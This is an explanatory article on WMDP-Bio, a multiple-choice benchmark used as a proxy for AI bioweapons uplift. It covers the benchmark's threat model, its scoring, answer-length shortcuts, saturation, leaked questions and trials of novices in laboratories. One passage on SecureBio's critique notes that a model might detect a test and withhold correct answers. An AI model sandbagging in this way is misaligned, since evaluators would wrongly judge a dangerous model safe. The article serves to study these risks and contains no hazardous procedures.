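# WMDP-Bio: a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge as a stand-in for AI bioweapons uplift

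## What is WMDP-Bio, and why does it test knowledge?

WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on areas of biology relevant to both medicine and biological weapons. It is the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released WMDP in March 2024 with a group of academics and technical consultants. The other parts cover cybersecurity (1,987 questions) and chemistry (408 questions). Researchers put the questions to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and use the number of right answers as a rough sign of how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The benchmark is also meant to test unlearning methods, which remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest.

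### The difficulty of measuring uplift

Governments and AI companies would most like to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. In principle, uplift is simple to measure. Researchers set two similar groups the same task, give both groups the internet but only one the model, and subtract one success rate from the other. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points.

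Experimenters can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they have to choose harmless work that resembles it and argue that the resemblance is close enough. Realistic work needs a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials), a lot of supervised time and experts to judge the results, and experimenters must repeat much of it for each new model. They also have good reason to withhold details, since publishing which steps a model makes easier would help people who want to make a weapon. There are no real cases to study instead. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened and that informed people still disagree about how much to worry.

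WMDP-Bio therefore measures a proxy, something researchers expect to track a thing that is harder or more dangerous to measure. The proxy is a model's dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar point about AI as a whole, that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities that make it promising for scientists. The problem is especially serious in biology, because a vaccine designer and an attacker both need to understand how a virus behaves.

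A score on the test indicates uplift only if it reflects what the model knows and that knowledge makes a difference to what a person could do with the model. Either condition can fail even when the other holds.

### The case for a public test

In October 2023 a White House executive order called for an investigation into whether AI could help malicious actors develop biological and other weapons. Government bodies and the large AI developers were already building their own evaluations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that developers kept these evaluations private, so outside researchers could not use them to test ideas for making models safer. They also objected that the evaluations were largely manual and that each covered only a few specific routes to harm. A model could do badly on every route tested and still be useful to a malicious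 actor on another.

The obvious reply to the complaint about privacy is that developers hide these tests because the contents are dangerous. Li and colleagues agree that a dataset of truly sensitive facts would make attackers more capable. They proposed instead to publish a broad test of less dangerous knowledge that correlates with the dangerous knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions on knowledge suit that plan because software can mark them without a human judge, on any model, as often as a researcher likes. This matters a good deal for unlearning, where someone adjusting a method may need a new score after every change. WMDP as a whole cost more than $200,000 to produce, or roughly $55 a question, but later users pay only for the computing.

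### The threat model and the six categories

Before writing any questions, Li and colleagues drew up a threat model, an account of who might attack and by what steps. In this model, AI could raise the biological threat either by lowering the skill needed, which would give more people access to existing weapons, or by opening up new areas of biology. The questions focus on agents that spread from person to person and could start a pandemic, though some cover lethal agents that do not spread. Li and colleagues expect most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make transmissible agents easier to obtain or modify.

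The steps follow a scheme that engineers use for ordinary biotechnology. The attacker starts with ideation, which means planning and choosing a threat. The attacker then repeats four steps until the agent is ready for release: design (finding the blueprint, such as a genetic sequence), build (the protocols, reagents and equipment), test (measuring the product's properties) and learn (using the results to revise the design).

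The team then worked with outside biosecurity experts to choose areas of dual-use biology that matched the chain, and sorted the questions into six categories.

| Category | Questions | Main place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use Virology | 228 | test and learn (closest fit) |
| Bioweapons & Bioterrorism | 449 together with the next row | ideation, release |
| Reverse Genetics & Easy Editing | see the row above | build |
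| Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens | 233 | ideation |
| Viral Vector Research | 228 | ideation |
| Expanding Access | 135 | build |

Reverse genetics means reconstructing viruses in the laboratory. Research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens is about how existing pathogens could become more transmissible or virulent. Viral vectors are viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells, and many gene therapies use them. "Expanding Access" covers knowledge that would let more people obtain dangerous agents.

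The test's coverage is uneven. The categories on enhanced pathogens and viral vectors, which Li and colleagues assign to the ideation step, make up 36% of the test, not counting questions on the history of bioweapons. No category belongs to the design step. For the release step, the team added nothing beyond what the historical questions already contain, because it judged further material too sensitive. Every question counts equally, so a WMDP-Bio score gives most weight to the areas where the team could write many publishable questions, which may not be the areas that would hinder an attacker.

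The choice of viral vectors as a topic also rests on a judgement that some people, such as a student of gene therapy, might dispute. Li and colleagues accept that the research has large medical benefits, but believe that wide public access to information about it offers little value and could do harm.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

To be safe to publish, the test had to ask about things close to the dangerous knowledge rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues sort knowledge by hazard, from general textbook biology, which any useful model should have, up to instructions for a weapon. WMDP draws three kinds of question from the range in between, which includes expert-level virology.

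A precursor is knowledge a person would need first. Research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones, so the team expects a model that loses the first kind of knowledge to lose much of the second. A neighbour is a safer fact from the same topic as a sensitive one. The paper's example comes from chemistry, where questions about a single topic, such as synthesis, range from harmless to very hazardous. A component is one part of a larger whole. In the paper's example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can test knowledge of one part without describing the weapon.

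How much a wrong answer shows depends on the type of question. A model that lacks a precursor or a necessary component probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. For a neighbour, the link is only statistical, since a model may lack one fact and still have the one beside it. Right answers show less than wrong ones for all three types, because a model that has one component may still lack the others.

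The caution that made the questions publishable also limits what they can measure. For the build step, Li and colleagues say that the material is mostly what a low-skilled person can readily find through routine online sources. But uplift is the help a model gives beyond such sources, and a model that knew only these answers would add little to a search engine. The questions are therefore useful only if models that do well on them also tend to know harder, less accessible things. The team's evidence for that link is a small test on 122 questions that it withheld as too sensitive.

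The team also preferred to test offensive knowledge rather than defensive knowledge. Biosafety procedures, for example, would have been a poor target for unlearning, because a model that lost this knowledge would be less useful to people trying to prevent accidents.

### Checking, removal and revision

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, basing them on what an adversary would encounter while developing a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations then checked each question for quality. In a separate safety review, domain experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed them immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those sections. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team checked the questions against US export-control rules, which restrict the release of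 certain technical information as well as goods.

The public question set was revised after its release, and the two versions still cause confusion. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the post in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced the project, describes 4,157 questions in all and an unlearning method called CUT. The team replaced both on 23 April 2024. According to its notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, it fixed formatting faults, removed some overlong cybersecurity questions, and removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", with thanks to people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also simplified CUT into RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The paper that Li and colleagues published at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, describes this later version, with 3,668 questions and RMU. The copy of the questions on the official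 download page, CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, is dated 27 April 2024.

A source that mentions 4,157 questions or CUT is describing the first release. Biology scores from before the April revision are not exactly comparable with later ones because the test changed somewhat. Two experts had checked every question in the first release, but readers at other organisations still found some that had too little bearing on harm to belong in the test. Dual-use potential is a matter of judgement, and competent people disagree about which questions have it.

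### Format and scoring

Each question has one right answer among four options. An invented and harmless example in the same format would be:

> Which gas makes bread dough rise when baker's yeast ferments the sugar in it?
>
> A. Oxygen
> B. Nitrogen
> C. Carbon dioxide
> D. Methane
>
> Answer:

The real questions are much more specialised. Each one appears below a short line introducing multiple-choice questions about biology. The prompt contains no worked examples, which researchers call a zero-shot test.

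A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In the original procedure, the model doesn't write out an answer. Instead, the marking software records whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability. Suppose the right answer is C, and after "Answer:" the model gives 8% to A, 3% to B, 40% to C and 5% to D, with the rest spread over other text. The software records C and marks it correct. It would do the same if C had 9%, because only the ranking of the four letters matters. The score is the share of the 1,273 questions marked correct. Li and colleagues used a standard program and standard wording because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers.

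Blind guessing on the 1,273 questions gives an average score of 25%, or about 318 right answers, and a guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. Guessing also makes middling scores look better than they are. On the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 63.7%, which on this assumption means that it knew about 52% of the answers. GPT-4, the strongest model in their comparison, scored 82.2%, which means that it knew about 76%.

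Developers still use the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of the model CWM, gives WMDP-Bio scores for CWM and three other open models. The scores range from 78.1% to 86.4%, each with a margin of about two points.

### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Li and colleagues claim less for these scores than the benchmark's name might suggest. They say a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that making a weapon requires. They reply separately to the objection that materials and practical skill are the real obstacles.

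A low score suggests that a model probably can't help an attacker much, because helping requires knowledge, even though knowledge alone isn't enough. This inference holds only if the questions sample the knowledge an attacker would want from a model, and if a model that knows the answers gives them on the test. The breadth of the question set helps with the first condition and is WMDP-Bio's main advantage over evaluations that follow a few routes in detail. But the set has no category for the design step and little on release beyond its history, so a model could in principle do poorly on the public questions and still know something important about those steps.

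## Does the score measure knowledge of hazardous biology?

The main evidence that WMDP-Bio tracks more dangerous knowledge comes from the 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, the model was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, where it scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after. Li and colleagues conclude that the public test is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

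The result does count for something. If Zephyr-7B had known many of the public answers but only guessed at the private ones, it would have scored about 25% on the private set, and the gap would have been obvious. Smaller gaps are hard to see with so few questions. When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 63.7% this gives:

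- private set: 1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 122) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points either way
- public set: 1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 1,273) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points either way

A real difference of seven or eight points between the two kinds of question could therefore go unnoticed.

Showing that public scores track private ones would require many models of different strengths, but Li and colleagues tested only one small model, before and after applying RMU. The result after RMU adds little, because RMU also lowered the model's scores on ordinary virology questions, so its private score was likely to fall anyway. The larger problem is that even a strong correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, since models that know more about one subject tend to know more about most others. A more informative test would be whether WMDP-Bio predicts private scores better than a general biology exam does,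 which Li and colleagues did not examine.

The private questions also came from the same writers and had the same format. Any habit of those writers that gives away the right answer would raise the score on both sets, and the two scores would agree partly for that reason.

### Answering without the question

The writers did have such a habit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that someone who always picks the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They had trained models on data from which they had filtered out hazardous biology, and they wanted to know whether the models were really ignorant or just good at multiple-choice tests. The longest-answer rule is an example of a shortcut, a cue in the options that lets a test-taker choose correctly without the knowledge being tested. It probably works because writers add detail to a true answer to make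 it accurate and take less trouble over the false ones. An invented, harmless set of options shows the effect:

> A. It melts.
>
> B. It cools the dough.
>
> C. It gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps in small bubbles, so that the loaf rises.
>
> D. It dissolves.

Most people would choose C without having seen a question.

To find out how common this is, O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the test. If their successes were unrelated, models with these scores would all be right on only about 180 questions, so they must have been responding to much the same features of the options.

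### Two corrected versions

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. One of them, WMDP-Bio Robust, drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The three models' options-only accuracy on these 868, calculated from the published percentages, is 34%, 29% and 27%, which is much closer to guessing. Some of that fall is automatic, because O'Brien and colleagues used the same three models to choose which questions to drop. A different model might still find usable cues in the remaining questions.

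The other version, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four options together. The software presents the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and records how much probability the model assigns to that answer's text. It averages over the length of the answer so that long answers aren't penalized, and counts the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

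They then scored seven models of modest size on each set of questions:

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust (868) | Verified Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
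| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Every model scores 8 to 10 points lower on the Robust version than on the full test, but the seven models rank in the same order on both. The full test may therefore not badly mislead someone who only wants to know which of two models knows more of this biology, at least among models like these. It is more misleading when people read the score as a measure of how much a model knows.

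The Cloze scores are lower still, by 16 to 26 points, and the order changes somewhat. The whole drop can't be attributed to shortcuts, because the Cloze format also prevents a model from comparing options, which is a legitimate way to use partial knowledge. A model may also give low probability to a correct answer because its wording is unusual.

### A score of 49% with no knowledge

Suppose a model knows none of the biology but picks up every cue in the 405 shortcut questions. It gets all 405 right and, by guessing, a quarter of the other 868, which is 217. Its total is 622 out of 1,273, or 48.9%. Under the earlier know-or-guess assumption, this score would mean that the model knew 32% of the answers.

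The same arithmetic lowers the estimates of real models' knowledge. If Zephyr-7B got all 405 shortcut questions right through cues alone, its estimated knowledge falls from 52% of the answers on the whole test to about 29% of the answers to the remaining questions. GPT-4's estimate falls less, from 76% to 65%. These are worst cases, since the models in the table missed 11% to 27% of the shortcut questions. But they show that shortcuts most distort the scores of weak models, the ones for which a reassuring reading matters.

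After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2%, well below the 49% that the longest-answer rule achieves, so it had lost the ability to use the cues as well as any knowledge it had.

### When the options carry real information

A model that answers from the options alone may still be using relevant knowledge, so it would be premature to dismiss all 405 questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can do this, using an example in which a soda can appears among options that include motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because cans are recyclable, in which case it has more or less answered the original question. Similarly, in the bread example above, a baker could recognise option C as a true account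 of yeast and guess what the question was.

Balepur and colleagues' tool tries to separate the two cases by having models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. If the choice is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, the tool counts the answer as a shortcut. The best AI judge they tried for comparing the questions agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. They applied the tool to 12 benchmarks but not to WMDP, so nobody knows how the 405 questions would divide.

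In *Deep Ignorance*, the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on the most heavily filtered data scored 49.1% on the 405 shortcut questions, against 73.3% for the unfiltered model. The gap was much smaller on the other 868 questions, 34.7% against 43.2%. Removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the shortcut questions if the cues were only a matter of length, so a model seems to need some familiarity with biology to use many of the cues.

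That familiarity may not mean that a model knows the facts. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to a filtered model's training data. They hoped to suppress the hazardous knowledge further, but scores often rose. False papers can't teach true answers, and they suspect that text resembling biology papers helped the models exploit cues in the tests. General practice with multiple-choice questions seems to matter less. When they trained the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 questions from other subjects, its Robust score rose by only two points, though its earlier training had already included many such exercises.

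The full score therefore probably overstates what a model knows, and the Robust score may understate it by excluding questions that a model answers correctly because it knows the biology. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the resulting range is roughly 65% to 72%.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores on WMDP-Bio have risen since GPT-4's 82.2% in 2024. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts o1, a later OpenAI model, at around 87% and the human expert baseline at 60%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) reported 90.9%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reported 90.0%. xAI ran both tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

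Passing the human baseline on this test is weak evidence of expertise. If 60% is the right baseline for the biology questions, then Zephyr-7B already beat the experts, and the longest-answer rule came within 14 points of them. That probably doesn't mean Zephyr-7B understood hazardous biology better than they did. The test ranges from the history of bioterrorism to gene therapy, and a specialist in one of these fields may know little about the others, while a language model is trained on text from many fields. Experts may also be less likely than models to use clues in the answer options to guess.

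The two Grok scores show saturation, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The scores differ by 0.9 points, or about a dozen questions, and at this level each has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Yet the two models differ in biology in ways that their WMDP-Bio scores don't reflect. xAI reports a rise from 71.1% to 80.7% on practical questions from LAB-Bench, a test of everyday research skills, and a fall from 87.0% to 79.6% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

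Other dual-use biology benchmarks have the same problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong and weak test-takers. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still separates models, and that recent gains are concentrated there. An overall percentage hides this pattern because a question that every model answers correctly counts as much as one that only the best can answer. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI lists WMDP among the tests that AI labs use, but considers a harder virology test substantially more informative.

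Saturation matters less for unlearning, where researchers want to see a score fall a long way from wherever it started.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Grok 4.6 missed about 127 questions. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the test, in which case even a perfectly informed model could not reach 100%. Refusals probably account for few of the misses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions, or about eight, and the other three models refused none.

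There appears to be no published count of wrong answer keys in WMDP-Bio. Expert checks before release should have caught the plain errors, but doubtful cases remain. O'Brien and colleagues reprint a question about why it is hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks in the historical record. The official answer gives one reason, but another option combines it with a second reason that also seems true. A well-informed person could easily choose the combined option and be marked wrong. Balepur and colleagues found that badly written questions in the benchmarks they audited tend to lower scores and can change how models rank.

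Leakage would instead raise scores. The questions and answers have been on a public website since 2024, and a model trained on them could recall the answers without understanding them. Training on the scientific papers behind the questions is different, because that is an ordinary way to acquire the knowledge. Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear word for word online. xAI says Grok 4.5's pretraining data ends in January 2026, almost two years after WMDP came out, so the data could include the questions. It is not known whether it does, or how much that raised the score.

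Leakage can't explain the shortcut results for at least one model, Llama 3.3. O'Brien and colleagues included it because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before the test's release. It scored highest of the three models when given only the answer options.

If the 122 withheld questions have stayed private, they could help detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised the public answers should do noticeably worse on the private ones. The margin of error is about eight points, so the comparison would reveal only heavy leakage, but whoever holds the questions could easily run it on current models.

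## Does a high score mean that a model could help someone make a bioweapon?

WMDP-Bio tests only whether a model knows the relevant biology. For that knowledge to lead to harm, the model must also convey it in a form a person can use, and the person must act on it correctly and have the materials, equipment and laboratory skill to finish the work.

People who disagree about AI and bioweapons often disagree about how much conditions other than information matter, and both sides can have a point. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs information, laboratory skill and materials, and has an independent 20% chance of getting each. The chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If a model raises the chance of getting the information to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. A sceptic can point out that the attacker still nearly always fails, while someone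 more worried can point out that the attack is now four times as likely to succeed, which matters a great deal if success means a pandemic. If the attacker has no chance of getting the materials, the overall chance is zero with or without the model.

### Quiz questions and troubleshooting

Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 and thought WMDP questions often resembled a science quiz. It suggested this may be because the test's developers built it to help with unlearning and did not try to capture practical laboratory knowledge. Someone whose experiment has failed usually needs to know why, which a textbook fact may not explain.

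Epoch AI prefers a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Test-takers troubleshoot virology experiments, often from a picture as well as text, and the question writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not online. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Guessing would score higher than that on WMDP-Bio, but the VCT is marked more strictly. A test-taker must pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones. A blind guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

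Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores on both kinds of test for the same four models. In BioLP-Bench, shown in the third column of scores, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | VCT (101 text-only questions) | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
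| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead on the VCT and 9 points ahead on BioLP-Bench. The BioLP-Bench gap is more certain, because its scores have margins of error of only about 3 points, compared with about 8 on the VCT, which has few questions. CWM scores lowest on WMDP-Bio but beats Qwen3-Coder at finding mistakes in protocols. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but among models that already score around 80% or more, WMDP-Bio seems to be a poor predictor of which would be better at troubleshooting. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at a high reasoning setting, which Llama 4 Maverick doesn't have. This fits the caveat by Li and colleagues that a model can know the facts but be unable to reason with them.

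### The first studies of people

None of these tests involves a person trying to use the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews four early studies that do. In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. The RAND Corporation (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants.

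Peppin and colleagues conclude that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. They also object to the studies' threat model. Gathering information is an early stage of an attack, and they found no study that connected it to the later stages of producing and releasing an agent. They want researchers to analyse the whole chain, with help from professionals who manage biological risks.

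The objection about the chain is still reasonable. The conclusion about uplift is now dated, because the newest models in those four studies were GPT-4 and Claude 3. It was also somewhat too strong for the evidence, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT but not WMDP-Bio. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of these conditions, usually on a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

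Novices with AI did far better than those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies. In their adjusted figures, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

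The main exception was a long virology task on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet-only group 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having AI. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from AI.

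Novices often did worse with AI than the AI did by itself. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult it. Novices may therefore miss much of the information a model could give them, so a benchmark score can overstate how much the model helps them. On one general test of hard questions, the novices beat the models, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

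Knowledge also fails to reach the user if the model refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI didn't indicate any difficulty with the models' safeguards. This suggests that refusals were a minor obstacle in mid-2025, though the safeguards may still have stopped some of these participants at times.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of practical work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols. Both groups had internet access, and one also had AI models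 with the safety filters off.

The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the reverse genetics that WMDP-Bio covers. The percentages below for three of the tasks and for pipetting were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. P is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to the AI group if AI made no difference.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | P |
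|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

The main outcome, in the last row, was five people against four. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all participants. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users also tended to get further through the tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more AI users than internet users completed the step.

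After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling of the success rate. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main sequence. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An earlier laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten participants and also found no significant difference.

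In the cloning task, AI users requested their materials sooner, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the laboratory trial. Companies have released stronger models since then, and by July 2026 xAI was comparing its Grok 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Better models should give wrong DNA sequences less often, though it is harder for a chatbot to fix a user's unsteady hands. The estimate of 1.42 may therefore be too low for current models,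 and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

### Are materials and skill the real obstacle?

Many sceptics would say they expected the laboratory result. In their view, an attacker mostly lacks equipment, reagents and practical skill, and would still lack them if better informed. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

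Li and colleagues expect AI to help with some of these obstacles, since an assistant could troubleshoot the steps where weapons projects get stuck. Obtaining materials also depends partly on knowledge. For example, the "Expanding Access" questions in WMDP-Bio touch on the screening and export controls that restrict who can buy dangerous material.

Epoch AI accepts that text-based tests miss manual skill, but says that expert virologists don't seem to regard it as much more important than other obstacles. It also points out that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Either side could cite the figure of 30,000. Those people are a tiny share of the world's population, but an attack might need only one of them, and information could be what that person lacks.

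The laboratory trial gives the sceptics less support than its main result suggests. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The trial can't show whether materials are the real obstacle, because the organisers supplied them along with the laboratory. It also included no experienced biologists, while SecureBio thinks the first people to misuse AI in this way will probably be almost capable of an attack already.

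### The case for benchmarks anyway

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that a good trial with people is stronger evidence than any benchmark, but defends benchmarks because they cost less. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to reuse. A trial large enough to be convincing costs millions, and new models may appear two months after it ends. The difference in cost is real, although SecureBio has an interest in this argument because it helped to create both WMDP and the VCT.

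SecureBio also makes the familiar argument that a low score can rule out danger. It lists what can go wrong, including leaked answers and saturation. A score can be too low if the testers don't draw out a model's full ability, if the model detects the test and withholds correct answers, or if the developer suppresses performance on the test but leaves the ability intact. It is often doubtful whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. Real-world usefulness may jump at some level of ability that nobody can identify in advance. The most realistic tests may have to stay secret, which prevents outside scrutiny.

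Errors that make a score too low can make a dangerous model look safe, and SecureBio notes that wrongly clearing such a model would be far worse than a false alarm. A model that lacks the knowledge can also use a text that someone supplies. The leading models all score far too high on WMDP-Bio for anyone to claim that they lack the knowledge, so the test can no longer rule out danger from them. A low score can still be used to argue that weaker models, and models after unlearning, are not dangerous.

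SecureBio proposes connecting the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would record where people in a trial went wrong despite having AI, check whether a benchmark detects the same weakness in the model, and then use that benchmark as an inexpensive way to estimate uplift for later models. No published study appears to have done this for WMDP-Bio. Zhang and colleagues left WMDP-Bio out, and Hong and colleagues chose their models by performance on other tests. In both studies participants could switch freely between several strong models, so the results can't show whether a model with a higher score helps people more. Testing this would require giving different groups models with different scores and comparing their results.

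### Tests that start from the attacker's work

Some newer tests are designed to be closer to what an attacker would have to do. For Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, experts first listed the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing and processing dangerous agents. They then replaced each agent with a less harmful one that has similar properties, and wrote 300 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. WMDP-Bio uses safer facts rather than safer organisms. Meta's test is still multiple choice, and the question format has a large effect on scores. Llama 4 Maverick scores 71.8% on the questions with one right answer and 40.7% on those with several. Meta also keeps the questions private, a practice Li and colleagues created WMDP to avoid.

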